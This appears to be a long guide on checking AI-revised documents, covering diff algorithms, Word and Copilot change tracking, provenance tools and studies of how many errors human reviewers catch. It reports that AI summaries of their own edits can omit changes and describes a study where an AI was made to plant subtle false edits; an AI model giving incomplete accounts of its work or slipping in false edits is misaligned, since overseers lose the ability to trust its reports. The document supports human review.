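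Much of this check can be automated. Danjou compares it to the tests that programmers run on every code change. For the ledger, a spreadsheet can check whether the number of entries, the total for each category and the overall total match the original. For a report, a script can list every number and citation that appears in only one of the two versions. Neither will catch a sentence whose meaning has changed while its figures stayed the same, so someone still has to compare the wording.

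The size and distractor experiments suggest giving the model less material. If only chapter 3 needs reorganising, the reviewer can send only that chapter, without the folder of background files, and paste the result back. The model then can't corrupt the other chapters, though it might miss cross-references to them.

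## Setting up version history and reading a diff

Comparing two versions of a 20,000-word report by eye means reading both, which takes nearly three hours, and the reader can still overlook a changed digit. Software can find every changed word in seconds if the reviewer saved the right versions before editing started, but the reviewer still has to judge which changes matter.

### How software computes a diff

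A diff program compares two versions by finding their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of items that appears in both in the same order, with or without other items in between. It marks everything else in the old version as deleted and everything else in the new version as inserted.

A diff can compare lines, words or characters. *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison* (Hunt and McIlroy, 1976) describes a program that compares whole lines. In its example, where each letter stands for a line, the old file is a b c d e f g and the new one is w a b x y z e. The longest common subsequence is a b e, so the program reports that w was added, x y z replaced c d, and f g was deleted.

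The method works the same way on words. Suppose a model changes "Melt 200 g of butter" to "Melt 800 g of butter" in a recipe. In the table below, the old words run down the side and the new words run across the top. Each cell gives the length of the longest common subsequence of the old words down to that row and the new words across to that column. If the cell's two words match, its value is one more than the value diagonally up and to the left. If they don't, its value is the larger of the values above it and to its left. Cells outside the table count as zero.

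| | Melt | 800 | g | of | butter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| of | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| butter | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom right cell shows that the versions share four words: "Melt", "g", "of" and "butter". The diff marks the leftover "200" as deleted and "800" as inserted.

Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, gives a formula for the number of marks. If the old text has N words, the new text has M and they share L, then

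D = N + M − 2L

Here D is 5 + 5 − 8, or 2.

For two versions of the 20,000-word report, the full table would have 400 million cells. Both papers describe ways to avoid filling in every cell. Myers' method takes more steps when there are more differences, so it is fast when a model has changed only a few sentences.

Unmarked text is identical in both versions, unless the software is set to ignore some changes, such as formatting. Hunt and McIlroy's program converts each line into a number to save time. Two different lines can occasionally get the same number, so the program checks in the original files that matching lines are really the same before reporting.

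### Small marks and serious errors

Now suppose the model had rewritten the instruction as "Heat the butter (200 g) until liquid", which has seven words, ignoring punctuation. Only "200" and "g" appear in the same order in both versions, because "butter" now comes before the amount. D is 5 + 7 − 4, or 8.

| Edit | Words marked | Effect on the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 200 g becomes 800 g | 2 | Four times as much butter |
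| Instruction reworded | 8 | None |

The harmless rewording gets four times as many marks as the wrong amount that ruins the dish, because it changes almost the whole line. The wrong amount appears as one small spot of colour, so a reviewer who looks for the largest coloured areas will spend most of their time on rewording. A line-level diff is no better, because it would report each edit as one changed line.

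In longer documents too, the amount of editing is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. In *Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024), annotators labelled every edit in 314 revised scientific papers. Sentence edits averaged 18% of the number of sentences in the original, and edits that affected facts or claims averaged 11%. Heavily edited papers often had few edits that affected facts or claims, which Ruan and colleagues take as a sign that the originals were badly written.

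### Reviewing a revision step by step

1. Save a checked baseline. Keep the last version that somebody has checked as a separate file, and put the date and the checker's name in the file name. Deal with any pending tracked changes first, so that it is clear which text was approved.

2. Ask for targeted edits. Name the passage and say what should change. If the model replies in a chat, ask it to quote each sentence it wants to replace in full, followed by the new sentence.

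3. Make one request per version. If a single prompt asks the model to shorten a section, update the figures and fix the grammar, the reviewer can't easily tell which request caused which change. Save the result of each request before making the next.

4. View the diff at word level. A line-level or paragraph-level diff can mark 150 words because one of them changed.

5. Read each change together with the sentence around it. "May" and "will" are both fine words on their own, and only the sentence shows whether the switch turned a possibility into a promise. Look closely at numbers, units, names, dates, citations and words such as "not" and "only". If the change affects a sourced claim, open the source.

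6. Accept or reject each change separately. If the reason for a change is unclear, reject it, because somebody has checked the old wording and nobody has checked the new one.

7. Search for knock-on effects. If the butter really should be 800 g, the shopping list, the calorie count and the size of the tin may now be wrong. The diff won't mark them, so search the whole document for the old value, and then look for anything calculated from it.

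8. Compare the final text with the original as well as with the last version. This shows any gradual drift, as well as anything that somebody changed between the saved versions.

Checking each edit is manageable for an ordinary revision. The papers Ruan and colleagues studied were about 5,000 words long and averaged 37 edited sentences each. At two minutes per edit, a reviewer would need about an hour and a quarter, plus time to open sources.

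Asking for edits as complete sentences makes it easier to put each one in the right place. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models to edit program code using several formats. One model completed 57% of tasks on average when it rewrote all the code, but between 14% and 38%, depending on the format, when it had to give the line numbers of its changes. Quoting the nearby lines instead of numbering them raised this to 54%, and replacing complete functions raised it to 57%. An edit fails if the quoted text is missing from the code or appears more than once. These were small models working on code, but a sentence that appears twice in a contract would create the same ambiguity.

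Cheng and colleagues also mention that models sometimes write a placeholder instead of repeating unchanged code. In a report, the equivalent would be a line such as "remainder of section as before". Anyone who pastes that reply over the original deletes the rest of the section, though the diff will show a long deletion.

If the AI can edit more than one file, the reviewer should compare the whole folder. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes a researcher who found a puzzling passage in a paper they were writing with a student. They traced it to an instruction so vague that the AI agent had also changed another file.

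### What Word and other tools record

Microsoft Word has three features for looking at changes, and they do different jobs.

| Feature | What it keeps | How it shows changes |
|---|---|---|
| Track Changes | Edits made while it is on | Marks them in the document |
| Version history | Past versions of the file | Opens an old version in a separate window |
| Compare | Nothing, because the user supplies both files | Marks the differences in a third document |

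Version history keeps earlier versions of a document but doesn't mark what changed between them. According to Microsoft's *View previous versions of Office files*, it works only for files in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's online storage services. Users can open an old version and restore it, or save a copy and run Compare to see the differences marked. People with personal accounts can retrieve only the last 25 versions, so after a long series of edits, the version they checked may no longer be available. On work and school accounts, the number depends on how the organisation has set up its storage.

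Word's Compare tool is on the Review tab. The user chooses the original and revised documents and whether to show changes by word or by character. Microsoft's *Compare document differences using the legal blackline option* explains that the source documents stay unchanged as long as the user leaves the results set to appear in a new document. If either file contains tracked changes, Word prompts the user to accept them before comparing. If a colleague suggested a new figure in the original and nobody approved it, Word then treats the suggestion as part of the original and doesn't mark it as a change. Clio's *How to Compare Two Word Documents in Microsoft Word (A Lawyer’s Guide)* advises law firms to record which comparison settings they used.

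Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, edits the open Word document directly. Microsoft's support page *Edit with Copilot in Word* says that Word tracks these edits if Track Changes is on, but that Copilot can't switch it on or off. However, a newer Microsoft announcement from April, *Copilot in Word* (Hendrich, 2026), says users can turn on Track Changes through Copilot, and a June notice (Microsoft, 2026) scheduled this for general release on Windows and Mac by early July. The support page probably describes an earlier version. It is safest to turn on Track Changes by hand and check that marks appear after the first edit.

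The support page also warns that Copilot may delete a comment when it edits the paragraph the comment is attached to. The newer version can manage comments, but because comments often contain the reasons for a particular wording, the risk of losing them is another reason to keep a copy of the document from before the edit.

Programmers usually keep their files in Git, a version-control system that stores past versions and can show differences word by word. It also works for reports written in plain text. The coding agent Claude Code saves checkpoints, which link copies of the files to the user's prompts, while another agent, aider, saves its changes in Git, as Xiao notes. Aider can carry out several instructions at once, so one saved change may contain the results of all of them. A checkpoint lets a reviewer return to an earlier version, but they still need a diff to see what the agent changed.

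Google Docs also keeps a revision history, which researchers have used to study how groups write together. In an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude chat, earlier drafts remain in the conversation, so a reviewer can copy two drafts into Word and run Compare. Anthropic released a Claude plugin for Word in April, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft Copilot in Word can now track changes and manage comments*.

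These features change often, so a two-minute test is worthwhile before using any tool on an important document. The reviewer can make a copy of a document, ask the AI to change one word, then close and reopen the file. They should then check whether they can still open the earlier text, whether the tool marks the changed word and whether it has saved the request. If it doesn't mark the word, they will need a separate comparison tool. If it hasn't saved the request, they can write it in the file name or a log.

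### Moved text, reflowed lines and full rewrites

Hunt and McIlroy's program has only three operations: append, change and delete. It has no move operation, so a paragraph moved from page 4 to page 11 appears as a deletion on one page and an insertion on the other.

Moving a paragraph can hide errors in a diff. Suppose the paragraph has 300 words and the model drops a "not" while moving it. The diff marks 300 words as deleted and 299 as inserted, and nothing draws attention to the missing word. If the paragraph had stayed where it was, "not" would have been the only word marked. According to Clio, Word's Compare can label text as moved, which helps the reviewer find both copies. To see whether the wording changed, the reviewer can paste the old and new paragraphs into separate files and compare those. Asking the model to do the move and the rewording in separate versions is easier still.

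A line-by-line diff can mark a whole paragraph as changed when only one word is new. This can happen in some text files, which have a line break every 80 characters or so. If a model adds a word to the first line of a paragraph and then rewraps the paragraph, words move from each line to the next. A word-level diff that ignores line breaks marks only the added word.

A full rewrite is the worst case for a diff. Myers points out that when two texts of equal length have nothing in common, the number of marks is twice the length of either one. For the 20,000-word report, this would be 40,000 marked words, which would take 2 hours and 48 minutes to read. Real rewrites keep some of the original words, but the diff can still be too cluttered to use. The reviewer should then either reject the new version and ask for targeted edits or check it as a new document.

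### Comparing meaning instead of words

Researchers have built tools that try to match passages by meaning. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys work on text revision and compares an ordinary diff with one of these tools. In its example, an author replaces "went on to conduct" with "performed". The ordinary diff marks the old phrase as a single deletion. The meaning-based tool marks "went on to" as deleted and pairs "conduct" with "performed", which is closer to how a person would describe the edit.

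The same example pairs "simulations" with "experiments", which Lan and colleagues describe as equivalent in meaning. A reviewer of a scientific report might well disagree, since a simulation runs on a computer and an experiment may not. Seeing the two words side by side is useful, but the reviewer should decide whether they mean the same thing.

Using AI to hide the unimportant edits is riskier. Ruan and colleagues used Llama 2, a 2023 language model, to sort edits into categories such as grammar, clarity, fact and claim. It was right 70% of the time and tended to label too many edits as clarity, including some that changed facts. Newer models probably do better, but a reviewer who hid the clarity edits would miss any factual changes mislabelled as clarity.

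Two texts can also have similar wording but different arguments. *ProofDiff* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mathematical proofs, where changing one assumption can affect everything that follows. The system uses a language model to map each proof separately. Each map lists the proof's claims and steps, links them to the original text and shows which depend on which. The system then suggests which parts of the two maps correspond, and a person can correct the result.

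In one test, Claude wrote a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and Gemini rewrote it using the same outline. ProofDiff matched every part except the definition of a prime, which Gemini's version didn't state separately. In another test, two proofs of the same inequality used different methods. ProofDiff's strongest matches covered only the shared definition and the theorem, which was correct because the methods had little in common.

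Tsafrir and colleagues tested only four pairs of short, AI-written proofs and judged the matches themselves. ProofDiff doesn't check whether a proof is correct, and an unmatched step may be new or may be one that it failed to match. Still, a map of this kind could help reviewers of other documents find what a change affects. If someone changes a contract's definition of "working day", the reviewer needs to find every clause that depends on it, but an ordinary diff marks only the definition.

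### Recording the request behind each change

A diff shows what changed but not why. To learn why, a reviewer needs provenance, a record of who or what produced each passage and in response to which request. Memory is a poor substitute for this record. Xiao cites research in which people misremembered after a week whether ideas and text had come from them or from AI, especially when both had worked on the text.

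Xiao's system, Reactant, released in September 2026, saves the exact wording of each request to the AI along with the text before and after the change. The author types an instruction, such as "shorten this," into the document beside the relevant passage. They can also limit which text the AI may edit or protect particular words. An agent such as Claude Code or Codex then carries out the instructions one at a time.

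The agent also has to declare how the old words relate to the new ones. For example, when it proofreads "We recieved report from the the editor yesterday", it reports that it changed "recieved" to "received", added "the" before "report" and deleted the repeated "the". Reactant checks that these words are in the declared positions and that the declared edits turn the old text into exactly the new text.

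An ordinary diff can't recover all of this afterwards, because the text before and after is the same whether an agent corrects a word or deletes it and independently writes a replacement. With the agent's declarations, a reader can click on a word and trace it through earlier wordings to the request that introduced it.

Xiao used Reactant to write the introduction to the paper about it. One request added a citation to a demonstration paper, and a later one replaced it with the original research paper but left the sentence it supported unchanged. A diff shows this as a tiny change to a reference, but the reviewer has to open the new source to find out whether it supports the sentence. The record shows why the citation changed, which may make that check quicker.

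In Reactant, "verified" means only that a record matches the text. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g would pass the check as easily as correcting a spelling mistake. Xiao says the record doesn't establish that the agent understood the request or wrote correct text.

The record can also have gaps. Of the 62 versions in the introduction's history, one was the starting text, 38 came from requests to an agent, and 23 came from changes made outside Reactant, such as typing or pasting. Reactant records that the text changed but can't link those outside changes to a request.

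The system works on plain-text formats, including Markdown and LaTeX, but not on Word files. The evidence that it helps is mostly anecdotal and comes from Xiao's lab and three colleagues who used it for over four months. Word users can get part of the benefit by pasting each request into a log beside the name of the version it produced, although this won't trace individual words.

### Why a summary can't replace the diff

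Most AI tools will summarise their changes if asked, but the summary can leave out an important change. A short summary is still much more pleasant to read than pages of coloured text, and Hendrich suggests asking Copilot to add a "Review Summary" of the pending changes to the top of the document.

Ruan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 42 revised papers. They gave it every edited sentence, labeled with the type of edit and the section it came from.

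| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits covered by the summary | 98.8% | 79.1% |
| Summary sentences that were accurate | 100% | 96.0% |
| Summary sentences specific enough to trace to an edit | 95.6% | 89.8% |

The papers averaged 33 edits each, so GPT-4 left out about seven per paper. It is an old model, and current ones would probably miss fewer. But GPT-4 was given a complete list of the edits, which a model describing its own work may not have. If a model changes a figure by accident, it may not detect the change and will then report only the intended edits. A diff shows accidental changes too, because the software compares the two texts directly.

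Asking the model whether its changes are correct doesn't solve this either. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Word* warns that Copilot "can't understand meaning or evaluate accuracy" and recommends reviewing its suggestions before accepting them.

A summary can still help explain why the model made a change, and a reviewer can compare it with the diff. If the summary lists three changes to the introduction but the diff also shows a changed number in a table on page 40, the reviewer should check the table first.

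## How many errors reviewers catch in a diff

Reviewers often misjudge changes even when a diff shows them every one. In one experiment, participants accepted about three-quarters of the false edits an AI suggested, although the software showed each edit in place and let them accept or dismiss it separately.

Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment in *Beyond the Chat*, using InkSync, a text editor they had built. This is early evidence from GPT-4, and the texts were emails of 100 to 400 words, so the experiment didn't test whether people stay alert through a long report. But because the researchers had the AI suggest false edits, they could count how many got through, which is rarely possible with an ordinary document.

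### False edits in plain view

InkSync has a chat panel beside the document. When the user asks for a change, the model returns targeted edits. The editor shows each edit as a small diff, with the passage underlined, the deleted and inserted words coloured, and buttons to accept or dismiss it.

Thirty-five people used the editing tool to adapt sales emails from a fictional travel agency to a particular customer and destination. The destinations were Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the researchers expected US-based participants to know little about. The chat alternated between its normal instructions and instructions to introduce subtle factual errors, and roughly half of the suggested edits were false. The paper's examples include a claim that sushi was invented in New York.

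Participants had five minutes per email. Without help in checking, they stopped 23.4% of false edits, accepting an average of 2.3 out of 3.0.

For another email, the editor also warned participants whenever an edit contained new, unverified information. A "Verify" button gave them search queries that opened in Google, and they decided for themselves whether the claim held up. With this help they stopped 43.5% of the false edits. (The paper's introduction describes this as a 44% reduction in the inaccurate edits accepted, but the number accepted fell from 2.3 to 1.7 per email, which is about a quarter.)

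Each participant also audited an email that someone had edited earlier in the study. The audit view highlighted all the remaining AI-written text, and the auditor had five minutes to mark each piece as verified, incorrect or uncertain.

| What reviewers had | False edits stopped or found |
|---|---|
| Edits shown in place | 23.4% |
| Edits shown in place, warnings and search help | 43.5% |
| All of these and a separate audit | 73% |

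The 73% includes errors that an auditor marked but hadn't corrected. By that figure, the audit found only about half of the errors that reached it, since (73 − 43.5) / (100 − 43.5) is 52%. This estimate is rough because the researchers audited only emails with at least five accepted AI edits, but it is close to the 54% detection rate among people judging an agent's results.

Participants were looking straight at these edits, but the new words fitted the email and the evidence against them was on another website. A check took 44 seconds on average, and InkSync suggested about six edits per email in the session with warnings. Verifying all six would have taken about four and a half of the five minutes, and participants verified about two.

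The warnings probably helped by showing participants where to spend their time. GPT-4 labelled each of its edits as adding information or not, and its labels matched the researchers' hand labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200. A model can often identify new claims even when it can't assess whether they are true. Reviewers can sort a diff the same way, skimming rewordings and checking sources for any edit that adds or alters a fact. Relying entirely on the model's labels is risky, though, because it may miss changes it made by accident.

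Everyone in this experiment saw the edits in place, so it can't show whether they would have stopped more or fewer errors in a rewritten email with no marks. The paper also doesn't report how many accurate edits participants dismissed. If they dismissed a quarter of those too, they weren't distinguishing accurate edits from false ones. We therefore can't conclude from this experiment that people reading a diff catch only 23.4% of errors.

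Some of the improvement with warnings may come from practice. Laban and colleagues number the tasks from one to three and don't mention varying the order, so participants probably edited the email with warnings after the one without. By then they had used the editor once and may have grown suspicious of it.

A diff also does little to expose the kind of errors that were planted, because most were new claims with no correct earlier wording to compare them with. When an edit corrupts a correct figure, the diff shows the old figure beside the new one, so a reviewer who doesn't know which is right can still ask why it changed. People may therefore catch corrupted facts much more often than invented ones. However, half of InkSync's suggestions were false, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that people would miss a larger share of false edits if they were rare.

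### Plain chat compared with visible edits

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether visible edits help. Fifty-two people each edited three emails, using three of six interfaces chosen and ordered at random. In the plain chat version, the AI made suggestions only in the chat window, much as ChatGPT does, and participants had to work them into the email themselves. Other versions put suggested edits in the document.

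The researchers planted no errors this time. They had GPT-4 list possible factual errors in the finished emails, then confirmed or rejected each one. They also counted unsuitable recommendations, such as a bike tour for a customer with limited mobility.

| Interface | Emails | Tailored recommendations per email | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34 | 2.9 | 9 | 3 |
| Automatic style and grammar edits | 32 | 1.5 | 7 | 1 |
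| Plain chat | 29 | 4.3 | 6 | 5 |
| Chat with edits in the document | 30 | 5.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Requests about a selected passage, with edits in the document | 32 | 5.1 | 8 | 5 |
| All the editing tools together | 35 | 4.9 | 8 | 3 |

The closest comparison is between plain chat and chat with visible edits in the document. Major errors were about equally common (five in 29 emails and five in 30), but minor errors were much more common with visible edits (15, compared with six in plain chat).

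This isn't good evidence that visible edits lead to more errors. People who used them also added more recommendations and so had more chances to get something wrong. Per hundred recommendations, there were about 12 errors with visible edits, nine with plain chat and 12 when people wrote without AI. (Some errors were exaggerated sales talk and had nothing to do with a recommendation, so these rates are approximate.)

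The 15 may also be partly chance, since the other two interfaces that combined AI requests with visible edits had far fewer minor errors. Together, the three had 32 minor and 13 major errors per hundred emails, compared with 21 and 17 for plain chat. The paper reports no significance test for these differences, and its counts omit any error GPT-4 failed to list. In these counts, showing edits in place made no clear difference to the number of errors in the finished emails.

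The plain chat version also differed from normal chat because the editor blocked participants from pasting more than 50 characters, to stop them from bringing in text from elsewhere. People using plain chat therefore had to retype most of what they took from it, which slowed them down but may have made them read it. Outside the experiment, people can paste a complete rewrite over their draft, and 17% of the 64 professional workers the researchers surveyed said they copy the AI's whole new version. A diff would probably help these people most, but the experiment didn't let anyone work that way.

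Visible edits were more convenient. Participants rated how easily they could use the suggestions at 4.3 out of 5 with visible edits and 3.2 with plain chat, and those with plain chat edited more slowly than those with no AI. But false edits are as easy to accept as correct ones. Accepting an edit takes one click, and InkSync's chat panel also has a button that accepts every suggestion at once.

A better test would plant errors in a revised document, give two groups the same amount of time to find them, and show the changes to only one group.

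### Larger changes get less attention

Programmers have reviewed diffs for decades, so there is far more data on code, though researchers usually don't know which changes were wrong. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that lists the edited files and shows a diff of each. Colleagues comment on particular lines, then approve the request or ask for corrections before anyone merges it into the main program.

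The classic advice on how much code to review at once comes from Smart Bear, a company that sells review software. In 2006 it finished a ten-month study at Cisco, where 50 developers had used its tool for 2,500 reviews. Reviewers logged far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines, according to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. The article recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, with a maximum of 400, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. According to the article, someone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

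These limits are less solid than they sound. Smart Bear counted the defects that reviewers logged, but nobody knew how many they had missed. A large change may simply contain fewer defects per line, for instance if most of it consists of renamed files. The reviews covered 3.2 million lines in total, or 1,280 per review, so Cisco's average was more than three times the recommended maximum. (A few enormous changes could account for that.)

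In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change, and reviewers of those changes logged hardly any defects. Writing the notes may have helped authors find their own mistakes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what they mentioned. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation. The second is more of a worry with AI-written changes, because a model can write confident notes on a change without having checked it.

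*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, September 2026), a much larger study, analysed 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files, from 182 open-source projects. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%.

Each additional file in a pull request multiplies the odds that a given file receives a comment by 0.913. If a file has a 50% chance of receiving a comment in a pull request with two files, its odds are 1 to 1. In a pull request with 12 files, its odds are 0.913 to the power of 10, or 0.40, which is a 29% chance.

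A reviewer may read a file carefully, find nothing wrong and leave no comments. Comments are also often about something other than errors. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which 75% of the defects found in code review affected how easily people could change the code later, not whether it worked.

Files changed in very small or very large pull requests needed later bug fixes more often than files changed in mid-sized ones. For each file, Rahman and colleagues looked at the next pull request that changed it and checked the descriptions of the edits for words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash". By this measure, more than 60% of files from requests with two or three files later needed a bug fix, compared with 35% for requests with ten files and over 59% for those with more than 20. They suggest that very small requests give reviewers too little context, while very large ones contain too much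 to keep in mind.

That is plausible, but small requests may also tend to involve files that were already troublesome. The study didn't control for how complicated a file was or how often people changed it. It also defines bugs broadly, classing 57% of all the files as faulty. Rahman and colleagues say the results don't mean that ten files is an ideal size. If they are right about context, that is another reason to read each small edit with the text around it.

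The order of the files may matter as well. GitHub, the website that hosts these projects, lists files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. Of the files listed first, 56.7% later needed a fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed 30th. The difference is small and might reflect what programmers put in files with particular names.

A controlled experiment by Fregnan and colleagues (2022), cited by Rahman and colleagues, gives stronger evidence. The 106 participants reviewed code and were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. They also spent much less time on the later files. This somewhat supports the suspicion that readers are less alert on page 60 than on page 2, although the participants were reviewing code files rather than reading a report. It is also another reason to put the riskiest changes first in a long diff.

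### When changes outnumber reviewers

AI tools also increase the number of changes waiting for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

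The company reached its target in about ten months. By then, developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
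| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the volume of pull requests had tripled, the number with a commented human review still rose by roughly two-thirds, going by these percentages, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Approvals without a comment stayed at around half of all requests. Some reviewers who approved without commenting may have read the change carefully and had nothing to say, so the fall in the share of requests with comments doesn't measure exactly how much careful reading was lost.

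He and colleagues found no sign that more errors escaped when there was less human review. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than to submit a new feature. The differences were 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, well within what chance could produce.

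This null result is only partly reassuring. The researchers couldn't see which files a later fix had changed, so they couldn't link it to the earlier request, and they describe the test as coarse. A two-week window also misses errors that take longer to surface, as those in the KPMG report did. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests in general. The data don't show whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but a slower decline is still possible.

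Public projects seem to have moved in the opposite direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people.

However, the trend depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had asked for it. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which, over time, individual reviewers approved more AI-written changes and commented less.

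When someone asks a model to revise a report and then checks the result alone, knowing what they asked for helps them spot changes they didn't want. But if they misunderstood a source when they wrote the request, they will probably approve the resulting error.

### Code has tests and prose doesn't

Before a person reads a pull request, software often builds the program and runs tests. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite research in which over 90% of the GitHub projects examined had set up such automatic checks. If an edit misspells a function's name or breaks a calculation that a test covers, the developer finds out before a colleague reviews the change, and the reviewer can concentrate on whether the change makes sense.

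A programmer's tools catch some kinds of error before a reviewer sees the code. Reports have no such filter, so their reviewers have to catch those kinds of error too. This is a good reason not to apply the company's null result to documents. An organisation that cut human review of its reports from 89% to 68% would have fewer other checks to catch what reviewers no longer did.

Errors in code are also more likely than errors in a report to be noticed eventually, because the program crashes or a customer complains. The fix then goes into the version history, so researchers can study errors that reviewers missed across hundreds of thousands of changes. A wrong market figure in a report doesn't make anything crash, and anyone who corrects it may do so in a new file with no link to the old one.

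Cisco's limits don't convert into word counts, because a line of code may be a single bracket or a dense formula. The finding that reviewers pay less attention to each part of a large change is more likely to apply to prose too, because it depends more on the reader's time and concentration than on the kind of text.

### Edits to documentation and shared documents

Software documentation is a useful middle case between prose and code. It is mostly prose, but programmers keep it alongside their code and change it through pull requests. For *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) collected 1,997 documentation-related pull requests from popular GitHub projects, 1,478 written by AI agents and 519 by people.

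The researchers found 119 files that a person had edited after an agent did. In 41 of these files (34.5%), the person deleted nothing. In another 61, the person deleted some lines but no more than the agent had added. Across these 102 files, 86.8% of the agent's added lines remained on average.

A correction normally shows up as a deletion and an insertion, so a person who deleted nothing probably didn't correct any of the agent's sentences in that edit. The text may have needed no correction, or the person may not have read it. Yamasaki and colleagues can't tell which, because they didn't examine review comments, where someone could have asked for corrections before the merge. The sample also leaves out files that nobody edited after the agent did, where unread text seems more likely.

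The study also found that 29.0% of the agents' documentation-related pull requests didn't change any documentation files, compared with 16.6% of those written by people. The way the dataset labelled the requests may explain some of this, but the finding is still a good reason to compare the list of changed files with the description of the change before reading either in detail.

People can also stop responding when there are too many suggestions. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) gave 30 people in 14 teams a shared editor to use for a week. Its AI agents could only suggest changes to the text in comments, and users could compare a suggestion with the original side by side before inserting it.

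When users gave an agent a task covering the whole document, it could comment anywhere, and these tasks produced 376 comments during the study. Excluding one team, users accepted only 16 suggestions from comments that agents had started, compared with 136 that agents had made in reply to a person's comment. Lehmann and colleagues report that participants ignored some of the agents' comments when they felt overwhelmed, and that participants also complained that the comments were too long.

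The researchers didn't assess the quality of the suggestions, so ignoring most of them may have been the right decision. It was also safe, because ignoring a comment left the document unchanged. If the agent had already edited the text, ignoring its edits would have left them in. Someone facing 300 tracked changes in Word can also accept them all just to clear the marks, which makes any errors harder to notice.

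Participants generally preferred to select a passage and ask an agent about it, because the reply then appeared where they were already working.

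## Checking a long document that has no earlier version

A diff compares two texts, but a reviewer checking a first draft has only one. Comparing a 20,000-word draft with a blank file marks every word as inserted, so the reviewer still has to read the whole draft. After a full rewrite, a diff can mark twice as many words because it shows the old text as deleted and the new text as inserted.

Even with a good version history, some problems never appear in a diff. If a market report leaves out the largest competitor, it can go through ten rounds of edits without anyone noticing, because the software compares only what somebody wrote. Diffs also don't mark errors that were already in the baseline.

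The reviewer therefore has to check the text itself, usually without enough time to check all of it. Suppose the report has 60 pages and 400 checkable claims. Of these, 150 cite a source, and the rest are uncited facts, dates, totals and calculations. It makes sense to reduce the work first, let software do what it can, and only then decide which claims a person should check.

### Ask for less and approve it in stages

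The easiest way to save checking time is to keep the document short. In *TreeWriter*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) surveyed six researchers who regularly write long documents. One usually writes a one-page draft and asks an AI to expand it to ten, which "saves about a week of work". Somebody then has to check nine added pages, though the original page would be enough for many purposes. Another researcher, who used the team's software, found that AI paragraphs seemed fine at first but were "overly verbose with lots of repetitive ideas". Repetition adds reading time, and the AI may get a figure wrong each time it restates it.

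The reviewer should ask for an outline before the model writes any prose. An outline takes a few minutes to read and is the best place to catch omissions, provided the reviewer has already listed what the report needs to cover. Someone who reads the outline before making that list will probably judge the outline by its own headings.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how hard it is to notice something missing. The software it describes answers questions about food from a database of facts. In an early version, a table beside the answer listed the terms the software had looked up. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the table included gout but not spinach. Nothing in the table was wrong, so the user had to notice that a row was missing. The paper concludes that nobody can verify information missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.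 A reviewer who is new to a subject should therefore get the list from someone who knows it, or from an earlier report of the same kind.

Once the outline is settled, the model can write one section at a time and wait for approval. TreeWriter, which is built for this, stores a document as a tree in which each branch holds an outline of the text below it. The AI can write paragraphs from the outline or update them after the outline changes. Every AI edit appears with the old text on the left and the marked changes on the right, and the software keeps each version the writer accepts. The same routine works in an ordinary chat if the reviewer saves each approved section as a file.

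Approving sections one by one also makes diffs useful again. If the model later changes an approved section, the reviewer can compare it with the approved version and see exactly what changed.

The evidence that staged approval catches more errors is weak. In a lab study by Zhang and colleagues, 12 students edited a 4,000-word article and wrote a short essay, once in TreeWriter and once in Google Docs with Gemini. They rated their control over edits in the article at 5.0 out of 7 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs, but with so few people the difference could be chance. The researchers didn't count errors. One participant quickly noticed that the AI had turned a point about plagiarism into one about cheating, but many participants said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely, even though the software made them confirm each one.

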